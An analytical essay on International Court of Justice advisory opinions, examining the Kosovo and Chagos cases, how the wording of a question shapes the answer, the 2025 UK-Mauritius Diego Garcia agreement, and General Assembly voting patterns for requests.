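The opinion accounts for much less of what governments did on arms and sanctions. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel under its own licensing rules, because of the risk that Israel would use the equipment unlawfully in Gaza. In August 2025, after Israel decided to take over Gaza City, Germany stopped approving exports of equipment for use in Gaza. It resumed in November, after the ceasefire. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Norway imposed sanctions on two Israeli ministers in June 2025, citing incitement to violence against Palestinians. Governments were reacting mainly to the war, and they would probably have taken most of these steps without the opinion.

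Courts have used the opinions more readily to state the law than to dictate policy. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice cited the wall opinion when it required labels to identify goods from settlements. But in June 2025 the High Court in London refused to stop Britain supplying F-35 fighter jet parts that might reach Israel, because it considered the decision one for ministers. A Dutch appeal court reasoned similarly that November, when it rejected campaign groups' demand for a complete ban on arms exports to Israel and on trade with the settlements.

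Diplomats also continue to rely on the opinions. Israel has begun a new process for registering land in the West Bank, and in November 2026 the Dutch government warned that Palestinians could lose property if their old ownership documents were missing or rejected, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands backs ICJ ruling as Israel's West Bank land registration raises annexation fears* (2026). The Dutch government also raised one Palestinian family's case with Israel.

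## 2008 to 2010: Kosovo, and how the wording of a question shapes the answer

In 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court what legal consequences followed from Israel's construction of the wall. In 2008 it asked only whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful, and the Court's reading of that question largely determined its answer.

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a mostly ethnic Albanian population. After the war there in 1999, Security Council resolution 1244 put it under UN administration, which suspended Serbia's authority but not its sovereignty. The UN mission set up local bodies called the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government, including an elected parliament, and limited their powers in a Constitutional Framework. After talks on Kosovo's final status failed, 109 of the parliament's 120 members met in Pristina on 17 February 2008 and declared independence.

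Serbia alone sponsored the request that followed. On 8 October 2008 the General Assembly voted 77 to six, with 74 abstentions, to ask whether "the unilateral declaration of independence by the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was "in accordance with international law".

### Whether to answer

Serbia had told the Assembly that a vote against the request would deny states judicial recourse through the UN. Opponents quoted this to argue that the request served one state. The International Court of Justice (2010), in *Accordance with international law of the unilateral declaration of independence*, agreed that its advisory jurisdiction "is not a form of judicial recourse for States". But because the opinion would go to the Assembly, the Court considered Serbia's motives irrelevant.

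A more serious objection was that Kosovo was a matter for the Security Council. The Assembly had debated Palestine for decades before it asked about the wall, but it had to create a new agenda item for Serbia's request. Tomka (2010), in *Declaration of Vice-President Tomka*, argued that the Assembly did not have "sufficient interest" in an opinion. The majority replied that the Assembly's interest depended on what it might discuss or recommend in future. They added that the Assembly had passed six resolutions on human rights in Kosovo and approved the UN mission's budget every year.

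Five of the fourteen judges voted against answering, compared with one in 1996 and one in 2004. Their doubts were reasonable, because nearly any international subject might come before the Assembly one day. In 1975, by contrast, the Court had identified decisions about Western Sahara that the Assembly still had to make.

### How the Court narrowed the question

The Court called the question "narrow and specific". The Assembly had not asked whether Kosovo had become a state, or whether other governments had validly recognised it. The Court observed that when UN bodies had wanted to know about "legal consequences", they had said so, as they did in the requests on Namibia and the wall.

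The Court then interpreted "in accordance with international law" to mean only that no rule prohibited the declaration. It contrasted this with a question Canada's Supreme Court had answered in 1998, whether international law gave Quebec a right to secede. The Court pointed out that an act can break no rule of international law without being the exercise of a right. It could therefore leave aside whether part of a state's population may ever break away, and whether a people can claim "remedial secession" from a government that has gravely mistreated it. The participants had expressed "radically different views" on secession.

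The narrower question was fairly easy to answer. States had often opposed declarations of independence since the eighteenth century, but their practice did not show that they considered declaring independence illegal. Several participants relied on territorial integrity, but the Court held that this principle governs only relations between states. The Security Council had condemned declarations in Southern Rhodesia, northern Cyprus and the Bosnian Serb republic. In the Court's view, it did so because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave violations of international law, not because they were unilateral.

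The UN's rules for Kosovo were a bigger obstacle to independence. Several states argued that the Constitutional Framework gave the Provisional Institutions no power to declare it. But this argument worked only if the Provisional Institutions had made the declaration, as the Assembly had said in its question.

The Court held that it could decide for itself who had issued the declaration, whatever the General Assembly's question said. In its first procedural order, it had already avoided the question's label by inviting the declaration's "authors" to take part. It found that they had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people, outside the UN framework. The original Albanian text did not mention the parliament and began with "We", unlike the parliament's usual acts. Kosovo's president had signed it although he was not a member of parliament. The UN's Special Representative had objected to earlier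 moves towards independence as beyond the parliament's powers, but had said nothing about this declaration.

The Constitutional Framework therefore did not bind the people who declared independence. The Court also concluded that resolution 1244 did not forbid them to do so. Earlier Council resolutions had made demands of the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name, but this one did not, and it did not say what Kosovo's final status should be.

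The finding on authorship is the weakest part of the opinion. Kosovo's prime minister and the president of its parliament had both referred to the parliament and the Constitutional Framework when they opened the meeting. A UN report the following month also described a session of the parliament. The Court dismissed that report as routine and not meant as legal analysis, but Tomka wrote that important Kosovo actors and UN officials had all considered the parliament the author. The Special Representative's silence is poor evidence for the finding, since he may have had political reasons for it. Limits on an office also do little to constrain officials if they can escape them by signing as representatives of the people.

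The judges found unanimously that they had jurisdiction, and by ten votes to four that the declaration "did not violate international law". Judge Keith of New Zealand, who had voted against answering, voted with the majority on the answer. Serbia had expected its question to help its case, but supporters of Kosovo's independence could now quote the Court's answer. In September 2010 the Assembly acknowledged the opinion without a vote and welcomed the European Union's offer to host talks between the two sides.

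### Silence and permission

Bruno Simma, the German judge, voted with the majority but thought its answer was too narrow. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he argued that "in accordance with" covers rules that permit an act as well as rules that forbid it. On the Court's reading, even a clearly recognised right to declare independence would not have changed the answer.

Simma also objected to treating everything the law does not prohibit as equally lawful, an approach he traced to the *Lotus* principle. Under international law, an act might be merely tolerated, permitted or considered desirable. The law might also be deliberately silent. He distinguished this silence from a *non liquet*. If states have chosen not to regulate a subject, a court can say so with complete confidence.

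His criticism is partly unfair, because the Court had itself said that the absence of a violation does not imply a right. But the Court did not say which of his categories the declaration of independence belonged to. A government deciding whether to recognise Kosovo would have wanted to know whether the law supported its independence or did not address it.

### "Permitted" or "prohibited"

States had argued about the same distinction in the nuclear weapons case. The Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "permitted", and some governments, relying on *Lotus*, complained that this wording implied they needed a rule authorising it. They also cited a 1986 judgment in which the Court said that only rules a state accepts can limit its level of armaments. Other governments replied that this remark was about possessing weapons, not using them. One suggestion was to replace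 "permitted" with "prohibited".

In its 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice looked for both rules permitting the threat or use of nuclear weapons and rules prohibiting it, and reported on them separately in findings 2A and 2B. In the Kosovo case, it looked only for a prohibition. The choice mattered more there because looking for permission would have led the judges directly to the question of whether a right of secession exists.

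The English and French texts of the nuclear question also differed. The English asked whether nuclear weapons were permitted "in any circumstance", and the French *en toute circonstance*, or "in every circumstance". Read literally, the French question was easy to answer, since a single unlawful use would be enough for a "no". The English could mean "in at least one circumstance", in which case the answer depended on whether any use at all was lawful, and the Court could not decide that. The judges declined to rule on the difference. They said the "real objective" was clearly to determine whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal.

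### The power to change a question

The Court says it may depart from the wording of some requests and clarify the wording of others. In 1928 its predecessor reworked a poorly formulated question about a Greek-Turkish agreement. In 1982 the Court clarified a vague question about a staff tribunal's judgment.

The boldest example is from 1980. Some members of the World Health Organization wanted to move its regional office out of Egypt, and the organisation asked the Court whether the notice clause in a 1951 agreement applied to such a move. The Court decided that the legal question "really in issue" was instead what rules governed the conditions for a move. It answered that the organisation and Egypt had to consult in good faith and allow a reasonable period of notice. A literal answer about the clause could have left both sides unsure what to do next.

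The Court does not always correct a bad question. When the UN's agricultural fund challenged the award to its former employee Ana Teresa Saez García, its questions to the Court contained arguments and assumed disputed points of law. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 1 February 2012* (2012), the judges said that questions should be neutral and these were not, but they answered them anyway.

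The obvious objection is that judges who can change a question can choose what they answer. In his Kosovo dissent, Koroma accepted changing a question only where this brings it closer to what the requesting body meant. *Begging the Question?* (2011) goes further and argues that the Court may interpret a question but that Article 107 of its Rules forbids it to change one. That article lists what an opinion must contain, including the reply to the question put to the Court.

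Koroma's limit is sensible but hard to apply, because an Assembly of 192 states had no single intention beyond the words it adopted. In the Kosovo case, the Court noted that the resolution's title did not say who had declared independence, and that no one had discussed the point in the debate. The question and the preamble did say who, but the Court gave more weight to the title, the only part of the text that left it free to decide the point itself.

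The Court also said it saw no reason to reformulate Serbia's question. Lando, in *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS*, thinks the Court did reformulate it, and had to, because international law does not govern declarations of independence, so the question as drafted was not a legal one. The Court considered a question about compatibility with international law to be a legal question, even if no rule forbids the act. That seems right, since otherwise the judges would have to know the answer before they could accept the question.

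The same argument came up over climate change. According to Papadaki (2026), in *In a general manner*, the Court said it was only interpreting the Assembly's question, but read it so broadly that the inquiry moved away from the responsibility of particular groups of states. Judge Yusuf thought the Court had reformulated the question. He argued that the Assembly had wanted to know the consequences when some states' breaches harmed more vulnerable states, and that the Court had produced a "scholarly dissertation".

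### Five questions compared

| Request | Main wording | Form | What the Court did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1994 | Whether their threat or use is "in any circumstance permitted" | Yes or no; names no state | Looked for both permission and prohibition, and gave six findings |
| The wall, 2003 | The "legal consequences" of the wall Israel is building | Open; presumes a breach; names Israel | Decided whether the wall was lawful, then listed duties for Israel and other states |
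| Kosovo, 2008 | Whether the declaration is "in accordance with international law" | Yes or no; names the authors | Looked only for a prohibition, and identified different authors |
| Chagos islands, 2017 | Whether the decolonisation of Mauritius was "lawfully completed", and the consequences of Britain's continued administration | Yes or no, then open; names Britain | Declined to reformulate, and answered both parts |
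| Climate change, 2023 | States' "obligations", and the "legal consequences" where they have caused significant harm | Open in both parts; names no state | Described the duties of all states and judged no state's conduct |

### What a drafter controls

A yes-or-no question can produce a sentence that newspapers and ministers will quote, but that sentence may favour the asker's opponents, as Serbia found. An open question carries less of this risk because it rarely gives them a simple victory. However, it lets the judges decide how much detail to give, and Lando warns that very general questions can make the answers less useful.

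Serbia could have asked about the declaration's legal consequences, which would probably have forced the Court to discuss statehood and recognition. But dozens of governments had already recognised Kosovo, and they would have had more reason to vote against a question that invited the Court to judge their decisions. Serbia could also have asked whether Kosovo had a right to secede, but the Court might have said yes.

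A request for "legal consequences" usually presumes a breach. This made sense for Namibia, where the Security Council had already declared South Africa's presence illegal. In the wall case the Court held that the phrase necessarily included whether the wall was illegal, and examined that first. JUSTICE (2025), a Jewish lawyers' journal, quotes a judge who called the request "far from being 'legally neutral'". He thought the Court should have reconsidered the wording on its own initiative instead of attributing to the Assembly an assumption the Assembly had evidently not made. JUSTICE makes a similar complaint about the 2022 request, which referred to Israel's "ongoing violation" of the Palestinians' right to self-determination. Presuming a breach lets the Court address the duties of other states, but it can lose the votes of governments that condemn the conduct and still want a fair question.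 The judges also aren't bound by the presumption and may find no breach.

The Chagos drafters avoided part of this problem by asking about legality before consequences. The first part of their question also concerned decolonisation, which is the Assembly's own work, and they did not ask in either part who owned the islands. Lando suspects that the wall and Chagos questions used the language of common interest to bring bilateral disputes before the Court. The disputes were still apparent, but this wording gave the judges a reason to answer.

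Naming a state makes an answer more specific, but it also strengthens the consent objection and gives that state's allies a reason to vote no. The climate request named no state, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote after its sponsor, Vanuatu, had repeatedly changed the wording to win support. Because the request named no state, the Court did not say which states had broken the law. Leaving out names does not always win votes, though. The nuclear question named no state, but everyone knew which governments had the weapons, and 43 states voted against it.

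Drafters can also list the law they want the Court to consider. The wall request mentioned the Fourth Geneva Convention, the Chagos request cited the Assembly's resolutions on decolonisation, and the climate request listed several treaties. A list makes it harder for the Court to overlook a source, but states that have not joined a treaty, or that deny a resolution's legal force, may object to its inclusion. A list also does not control the outcome. Serbia's question mentioned only "international law", and the Court still examined resolution 1244 and even the Constitutional Framework, a regulation written by UN administrators. Serbia lost on both because of how the Court read them and who it concluded had issued the declaration.

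## 2017 to 2026: the Chagos opinion and the Diego Garcia agreement

In June 2017 the General Assembly asked the Court whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius after separating the Chagos islands from it. Mauritius had claimed the islands since 1980, and Britain had refused every proposal to let judges decide the claim. The Court answered the Assembly over Britain's objection. Six years later Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritius as sovereign, but the treaty is still not in force.

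### Detachment and removal

The Chagos Archipelago consists of more than 60 small islands in the Indian Ocean, about 2,200 kilometres from the main island of Mauritius. France ceded Mauritius and the archipelago to Britain in 1814, and Britain governed the archipelago as a dependency of its colony of Mauritius. In 1964 the United States told Britain it wanted a military site on Diego Garcia, the largest of the islands. Britain decided to separate the archipelago from Mauritius before the colony became independent.

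In *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the Court used British archives to reconstruct the negotiations over the islands. The premier of Mauritius, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, insisted on a 99-year lease of the islands, which the British refused. In September 1965, the day before Ramgoolam met Prime Minister Harold Wilson, Wilson's private secretary wrote that the object was "to frighten him with hope". Wilson told Ramgoolam that he could go home with independence or without it, and that Britain could detach the islands with his agreement or by its own order. Ramgoolam accepted in principle the same day, in return for up to £3 million and a promise that Mauritius would get the islands back when nobody needed them for defence. In November Britain put Chagos into a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory. The General Assembly responded in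 December by asking Britain not to dismember Mauritius.

Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed the islanders or stopped them from returning. It evicted as many as 2,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). In the early 1980s, 1,344 of them shared about £4 million in compensation. To collect it, they had to sign or thumbprint a form giving up their right to return. The form was in English, with no Creole translation. Britain told the Court in 2018 that its treatment of the Chagossians had been "shameful and wrong", but it still did not let them go back.

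### No court for Mauritius

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2019), by Joan Donoghue, the Court's American judge, lists Mauritius's attempts to get a ruling. In 2001 Mauritius proposed that it and Britain go to the Court together, and Britain declined. Britain's general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. When Mauritius said in 2004 that it would leave the Commonwealth to escape this exclusion, Britain extended it to former members. In 2011 Mauritius tried to use the convention against racial discrimination, which lets states take some disputes to the Court. Britain replied that there was no dispute under that convention.

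Mauritius did better in an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It challenged a marine reserve that Britain had declared around the islands in 2010, arguing that Britain was not the "coastal state" and had no right to declare one. In 2015 the arbitrators held that they could not decide who was sovereign, because that dispute did not concern the convention. They did find that Britain had breached the convention in creating the reserve, and that its promise to return the islands was legally binding. But the promise set no date for their return, and in 2016 Britain and the United States let their agreement on the base continue for another twenty years.

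Mauritius then turned to the Assembly, where the African states sponsored its request.

### Sovereignty or decolonisation

Britain objected that the request put a bilateral dispute over sovereignty before the Court. It said the dispute had arisen between the two governments in the 1980s, long after Mauritius became independent. The Assembly's questions did not mention sovereignty, but the judges could not answer them without deciding whether the deal of September 1965 was valid. *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences of the Separation* (2019), a blog article, calls this objection the most controversial reason offered for refusing to give an opinion. Allen (2019), in *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius*, recalls that observers had thought the Court might avoid the case because of the objection.

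The Court voted twelve to two to answer. It held that the Assembly was seeking help with its own work on decolonisation, not trying to settle a territorial dispute, and that the issues were inseparable from the "broader frame of reference" of decolonisation. The Court might have to rule on points that divided Britain and Mauritius, but it did not think this meant it was dealing with a bilateral dispute.

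The history supports part of this reply. The Assembly had objected to the detachment in 1965, when Mauritius was still a colony and could not itself have taken Britain to any court. The UN's interest therefore predates the bilateral dispute, even on Britain's account of when that dispute began.

The reply is weaker on the consequences for Britain. The Court quoted its 1975 test, which depends on the effect of an answer, but relied mainly on the Assembly's purpose in asking. A request can have a proper purpose and still produce a ruling on a dispute that a state has refused to litigate. Even Vice-President Xue of China, who fully agreed with the opinion, wrote in a declaration that it was "a plain fact" that Britain and Mauritius had been in dispute for decades.

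### The findings of February 2019

The judges first had to establish what the law was between 1965 and 1968. They held that colonial peoples already had a right to self-determination under customary international law, and that the right applied to a colony's territory as a whole. A colonial power could detach part of a colony only if the people concerned had freely and genuinely agreed.

The Court did not accept Ramgoolam's agreement as consent of that kind. Mauritius was under British authority at the time, and its constitution gave its representatives little real power. The judges reasoned that a deal between Britain and ministers of its own colony was not an international agreement, and that they had to examine consent especially closely when a colonial power was creating a new colony from an existing one.

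The Court concluded, by thirteen votes to one on each point, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius in 1968, that it had to end its administration of Chagos "as rapidly as possible", and that all UN members had to cooperate with the UN to complete the decolonisation. Judge Tomka of Slovakia, who had voted with Donoghue against answering, supported all three conclusions.

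The Chagossians got less from the opinion than Mauritius did. The Court applied a right to self-determination that belonged to the people of Mauritius as a whole, and did not consider whether the Chagossians were a separate people with their own right. It described their resettlement as a human rights issue and left it to the General Assembly.

### Judge Donoghue's dissent

Donoghue agreed that the separation of the islands and the treatment of the Chagossians "cry out for an authoritative judicial pronouncement". She also accepted that the questions were inseparable from decolonisation. But she thought Mauritius had failed to get Britain into court and had used the Assembly to obtain the same ruling through an advisory opinion.

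She relied heavily on Mauritius's own statement to the Court that deciding the decolonisation issue would "fully" dispose of sovereignty. The Court avoided the word "sovereignty", but in her view an order to leave could only mean that Britain had to give up sovereignty to Mauritius. The judges could not give Britain the assurance about existing rights that they had given Spain in 1975.

Donoghue also argued that the "broader frame of reference" could justify an opinion on almost any dispute, because the Court could find such a frame whenever enough Assembly members voted to request an opinion. She called the Court's repeated promise to protect consent a hollow "incantation". She would have accepted a narrower opinion on whether a right to self-determination existed in the 1960s and what it required of colonial powers, but not on Britain's conduct or present obligations.

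Her narrower opinion would have been of limited use, because the Assembly had already said in 1965 what it thought the law required and now wanted to know whether Britain had complied. But she was right that the Court had, in effect, decided the substance of a claim that Britain had deliberately kept away from judges for almost two decades. One can argue that a colonial power should not be able to block scrutiny of how it ended colonial rule, but that would justify an exception to the principle of consent, which the Court maintained it did not need.

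### A missed deadline and a boundary case

Britain answered that it had received an advisory opinion, not a judgment, and that it had no doubt about its sovereignty over the islands. On 22 May 2019 the General Assembly voted 116 to six, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain withdraw from them within six months. Australia, Hungary, Israel, the Maldives and the United States voted with Britain. Britain had not withdrawn when the deadline passed in November.

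The Maldives had a practical reason to care about the vote because it lies north of Chagos, and Mauritius wanted to draw a maritime boundary between the two archipelagos, which it could do only if Chagos was Mauritian. The two states took the case to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). According to a comment on the case from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Maldives objected that Britain was an "indispensable third party" and that the chamber had no power to decide who was sovereign over Chagos. International courts normally refuse to decide a case if they would first have to rule on the rights of a state that is not taking part.

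In ITLOS's *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Mauritius and Maldives* (2021), the chamber rejected both objections. It gave the 2019 opinion "legal effect" while accepting that it was not binding. If Britain had detached the islands unlawfully and had to leave, the chamber could infer that Mauritius was sovereign. It treated Britain's continuing claim as a mere assertion, so Britain did not need to be present.

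The chamber also relied on the Assembly's resolution. In a passage republished by LALIT, a left-wing Mauritian party, it said the Court had entrusted the Assembly with completing the decolonisation of Mauritius, which made the resolution relevant to the islands' legal status. The chamber added that Britain's failure to meet the deadline strengthened its conclusion. Neither the opinion nor the resolution bound Britain, but the chamber relied on both in a judgment that bound Mauritius and the Maldives. A second judgment drew the boundary in 2023. The law firm Fietta's *ITLOS delimits maritime boundary in Mauritius v. Maldives* notes that the chamber rejected Mauritius's separate claim to seabed beyond 200 nautical miles because the geology was uncertain.

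Eichberger (2021), in *The Legal Effect of ICJ Advisory Opinions Redefined?*, calls the chamber's reading of "legal effect" progressive, meaning that it goes beyond settled law. The main difficulty is that the two rulings rest on incompatible reasons. The Court said in 2019 that it could answer without Britain's consent because it was not resolving a territorial dispute, but the chamber said in 2021 that it could proceed without Britain because the Court's answer had, in substance, resolved one.

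The chamber's inference was still reasonable, because once the Court had found that Chagos was part of Mauritius and that Britain had to leave, no other state had a plausible claim. Donoghue had drawn the same inference in her dissent. The contradiction therefore weakens the Court's explanation of why it could answer more than it weakens the chamber's reading of what the Court had decided.

### The agreement of May 2025

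In November 2022 Britain's Conservative government announced negotiations with Mauritius over sovereignty that would take account of the legal proceedings. Labour continued the talks after winning the 2024 election. A change of government in Mauritius and arguments about money delayed them, but the two countries signed an agreement on 22 May 2025, with the support of the Trump administration.

| Subject | Main terms |
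|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Mauritius is sovereign over all the islands, including Diego Garcia |
| Lease | Britain keeps the powers it needs to run Diego Garcia for 99 years, with a possible extension of 40 years |
| Payments to Mauritius | £165 million a year for three years, £120 million a year for the next ten, then a sum linked to inflation |
| Other funds | £40 million for a Chagossian trust fund, and £45 million a year for 25 years for development in Mauritius |
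| Base security | British and American forces have unrestricted access; other countries' forces may not use the outer islands; nobody may build within 24 nautical miles of Diego Garcia without British agreement |
| Resettlement | Mauritius may resettle people on the outer islands but not on Diego Garcia |

Mauritius thus agreed to the kind of lease that Ramgoolam had asked for in 1965. By then his son, Navin Ramgoolam, was prime minister.

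The agreement does not match the opinion exactly. The Court had said that Britain must end its administration of the Chagos Islands, and Britain will go on administering Diego Garcia, the island that matters most to it. But it will do so with the permission of Mauritius, which was independent and free to refuse in 2025, as it had not been when it was a colony in 1965. A state that has completed its decolonisation may lease out a military base, and the Court did not say that the base itself was unlawful.

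### Why the treaty is not in force

Britain needed an act of Parliament before it could ratify the agreement. It also needed US consent to amend the two governments' 1966 agreement on the base, which provided that the territory would remain under British sovereignty.

In January 2026 President Trump called the transfer "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" while arguing that the United States should take over Greenland. Relations worsened when Britain at first refused to let American bombers attack Iran from Diego Garcia. It later allowed limited strikes on Iranian missile sites. In March Iran fired missiles at the base but missed. The bill to implement the agreement did not pass before the parliamentary session ended in May.

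Trump criticised the "terrible deal" again on 22 September, at his first meeting with Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said Britain could not go ahead without American support. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers by offering the lease. That seems a fair description of the result, although the United States would have had a say in any arrangement that left its base in place.

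Burnham has since said he wants to "recast the arrangement" and has suggested an agreement between the United States and Denmark over Greenland as a possible model, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). He has not explained what would change. After a Commonwealth summit in early November, he and Navin Ramgoolam agreed to draw up a joint plan by the end of the year, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026).

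Ramgoolam told his parliament on 17 November that Mauritius expected a clear roadmap by December and would not let two foreign states settle the future of its territory between them. Without progress, he said, it might use other means under international law. Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports that he also reminded Burnham that, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. This gives Mauritius some protection, but the duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not ratify. By early December 2026, Britain had neither ratified the treaty nor abandoned it.

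Chagossians disagree about the agreement. The Chagos Refugees Group, based in Mauritius, supports it as a way back to the outer islands. Others object that two governments negotiated over their homeland without them and that the treaty keeps them off Diego Garcia. In the early hours of 22 May 2025, two women born on the island, Bertrice Pompe and Bernadette Dugasse, persuaded a judge in London to halt the signing, but another judge lifted the order later that day. In June 2025 a group of UN human rights experts called for the agreement to be suspended and renegotiated because it did not let Chagossians return to Diego Garcia.

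In a later case that also failed, Misley Mandarin, a Chagossian opponent of the transfer, argued that Britain should have reconsidered the islanders' right to return before transferring sovereignty. Le Mauricien reports that the Court of Appeal rejected his challenge in November 2026, holding that the government had no duty to consult people about keeping things as they were. Because the treaty has stalled, the Chagossians still have no right to live on any of the islands.

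### Whether the opinion caused the agreement

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government said it had signed the agreement to protect the base. It feared that international courts might rule against Britain's claim to the islands, and that the base could not operate securely if other states did not recognise Britain's title. Ministers mentioned practical dangers such as losing access to radio frequencies, which a UN agency coordinates.

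Critics, many of them Conservatives, replied that Britain was free to ignore the opinion. It was not binding, and Mauritius could not sue Britain in the Court because Britain had excluded Commonwealth disputes from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Britain had ignored the opinion and the Assembly's deadline since 2019, and the base had kept operating.

The critics are right about the opinion itself, but Mauritius had another possible route to a binding decision. Britain is a party to the law of the sea convention and had already lost part of one arbitration under it. Mauritius could start another, for example over fishing or the marine reserve. The arbitrators had refused in 2015 to decide who was sovereign, but Mauritius could tell a new tribunal that it did not have to decide, because the Court had done so in 2019 and the ITLOS chamber had accepted this in 2021. If the tribunal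 agreed, it could treat Mauritius as the coastal state in an award that bound Britain. The award's main finding would then come from a non-binding opinion that Britain had objected to.

Mauritius might not have won. The chamber's ruling did not bind other tribunals, and Britain could argue that a state cannot bring a sovereignty claim under the convention by declaring the question of sovereignty settled. Britain has also excluded disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement under the convention. An award might have covered the waters around Diego Garcia without ordering anyone to close the base. The legal risk was real, but ministers could not show that a ruling would have stopped the base from operating.

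The timing suggests that the opinion mattered. Britain had refused for decades to negotiate a transfer, and it kept refusing for more than three years after the opinion. It agreed to negotiate the year after the ITLOS ruling, under a Conservative government whose party had rejected the opinion in 2019. By then, other UN bodies had begun to treat the islands as Mauritian. In 2021 the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, stopped recognising the territory's stamps. This was trivial in itself, but it gave Britain a reason to expect more serious refusals.

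Britain had other reasons to comply. It already had a binding duty to return the islands eventually, it was losing votes at the UN by wide margins, and Mauritius was willing to let the base stay. Keeping the base meant that Britain gave up unusually little militarily by complying. If Mauritius had insisted on closing Diego Garcia, Britain would probably have accepted the legal risk and kept the islands.

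Events since January 2026 also suggest that ministers overstated the urgency. Britain has put off ratifying the treaty because of American opposition, and Mauritius has not yet brought the case that Starmer's government feared. But Mauritius had a reason to hold back while it expected Britain to ratify, and would lose that reason if Burnham gave up the agreement.

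## 1994 to 2024: how the General Assembly majorities for these requests were built

Mauritius won the request for the Chagos opinion with the votes of 94 states, just under half of the UN's members. Four other requests since 1994 also passed without a majority of the membership, which is possible because the General Assembly counts only the votes for and against.

| Request | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes share of votes cast | Yes share of all members |
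|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1994 | 78 | 43 | 38 | 64.5% | 42% |
| The wall, 2003 | 90 | 8 | 74 | 91.8% | 47% |
| Kosovo, 2008 | 77 | 6 | 74 | 92.8% | 40% |
| Chagos, 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 | 86.2% | 49% |
| Israel's presence, 2022 | 87 | 26 | 53 | 77.0% | 45% |
| Climate change, 2023 | No vote | – | – | – | – |
| Israel's obligations to the UN, 2024 | 137 | 12 | 22 | 91.9% | 71% |

### Which majority applies

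Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, decisions on "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The article lists some of these questions, including recommendations on peace and security, the admission of new members and the budget. A simple majority decides everything else. Under the General Assembly's rules, only states that vote yes or no are "present and voting", so abstaining has the same effect on the count as being absent.

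The nuclear weapons vote is the best evidence of which majority a request needs. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (1994) shows 78 votes for and 43 against. The request passed even though a two-thirds majority would have required 81 votes, so the Assembly applied a simple majority. The other five recorded votes reached two-thirds, so they don't show which rule applied. Using a simple majority fits the Court's view, in the wall case, that asking for an opinion is not a recommendation.

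Opponents of a future request could try to raise the threshold, because the Assembly can decide by a simple majority that another category of question requires a two-thirds majority. It did this in 1961, at the urging of the United States and its allies, to make it harder for the government in Beijing to take China's seat.

Abstentions have mattered more than the voting threshold. If every abstaining state had voted no, the nuclear request would have failed by 81 votes to 78 and the Kosovo request by 80 to 77. If a two-thirds majority had also been required, only the 2024 request would have passed. After the Kosovo vote, the British delegate said it was striking that more members had abstained than voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Backing Request by Serbia, General Assembly Decides to Seek International Court of* (2008). In fact, slightly fewer had abstained. Britain was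 one of the states whose abstentions allowed the request to pass.

### Regular supporters and opponents

Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam voted for all six requests that went to a recorded vote. They belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which sponsored the nuclear request and spoke in favour of the requests on the wall and Chagos. The movement gives a sponsor many likely votes, but its members do not have to vote together. Indonesia, one of its founders, abstained on Chagos, and Chile told the Assembly that it could not associate itself with the movement's statement.

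The United States is the only country that voted against all six requests. Four small Pacific states, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru and Palau, joined it in opposing those on the wall, Kosovo and Israel's presence. Few other states voted against the first three requests that named a territory or a state. Three of the four Pacific states have agreements under which the United States defends them and provides much of their income, which is probably part of the reason they voted with it. The agreements do not explain the whole pattern, because none of the four opposed the Chagos request, and the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, voted for the 1994 request.

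Alliances were most visible in the nuclear vote. Fourteen of NATO's sixteen members voted no, and Canada and Norway abstained. Seven African states, all former French territories, also voted no. This fits the campaigners' account of French lobbying, though other former French territories in Africa voted yes or abstained.

### European abstention

European governments have often agreed that a state was breaking the law without agreeing that the Assembly should ask the Court about it. In October 2003 the Assembly voted 144 to four for a European Union resolution demanding that Israel stop building the wall and take down what it had built in occupied territory. Seven weeks later the request for an opinion got only 90 votes, and all fifteen EU members and the ten countries about to join abstained.

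Italy, speaking for the Union, argued that an opinion would not help the two sides resume talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Requesting International Court of Justice*. Cyprus, one of the ten, favoured using the Court but said it had abstained to preserve the Union's unity. A common European position on a divisive request is therefore likely to be an abstention, which does not hurt the sponsors.

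The Union had no common position by December 2022, when the Assembly asked about the legality of Israel's presence in the occupied territory. Seven members voted yes, nine voted no and eleven abstained (UN General Assembly, *56th plenary meeting*, 2022). The sponsors had put the request into the Assembly's annual resolution on Israeli practices, which kept some habitual supporters. Portugal doubted that the request belonged there but voted yes, as it had in earlier years. Mongolia also voted yes but recorded reservations about the paragraph containing the questions. Portugal and Malta said the sponsors should have consulted more, and Romania said more preparation was needed to assess the implications.

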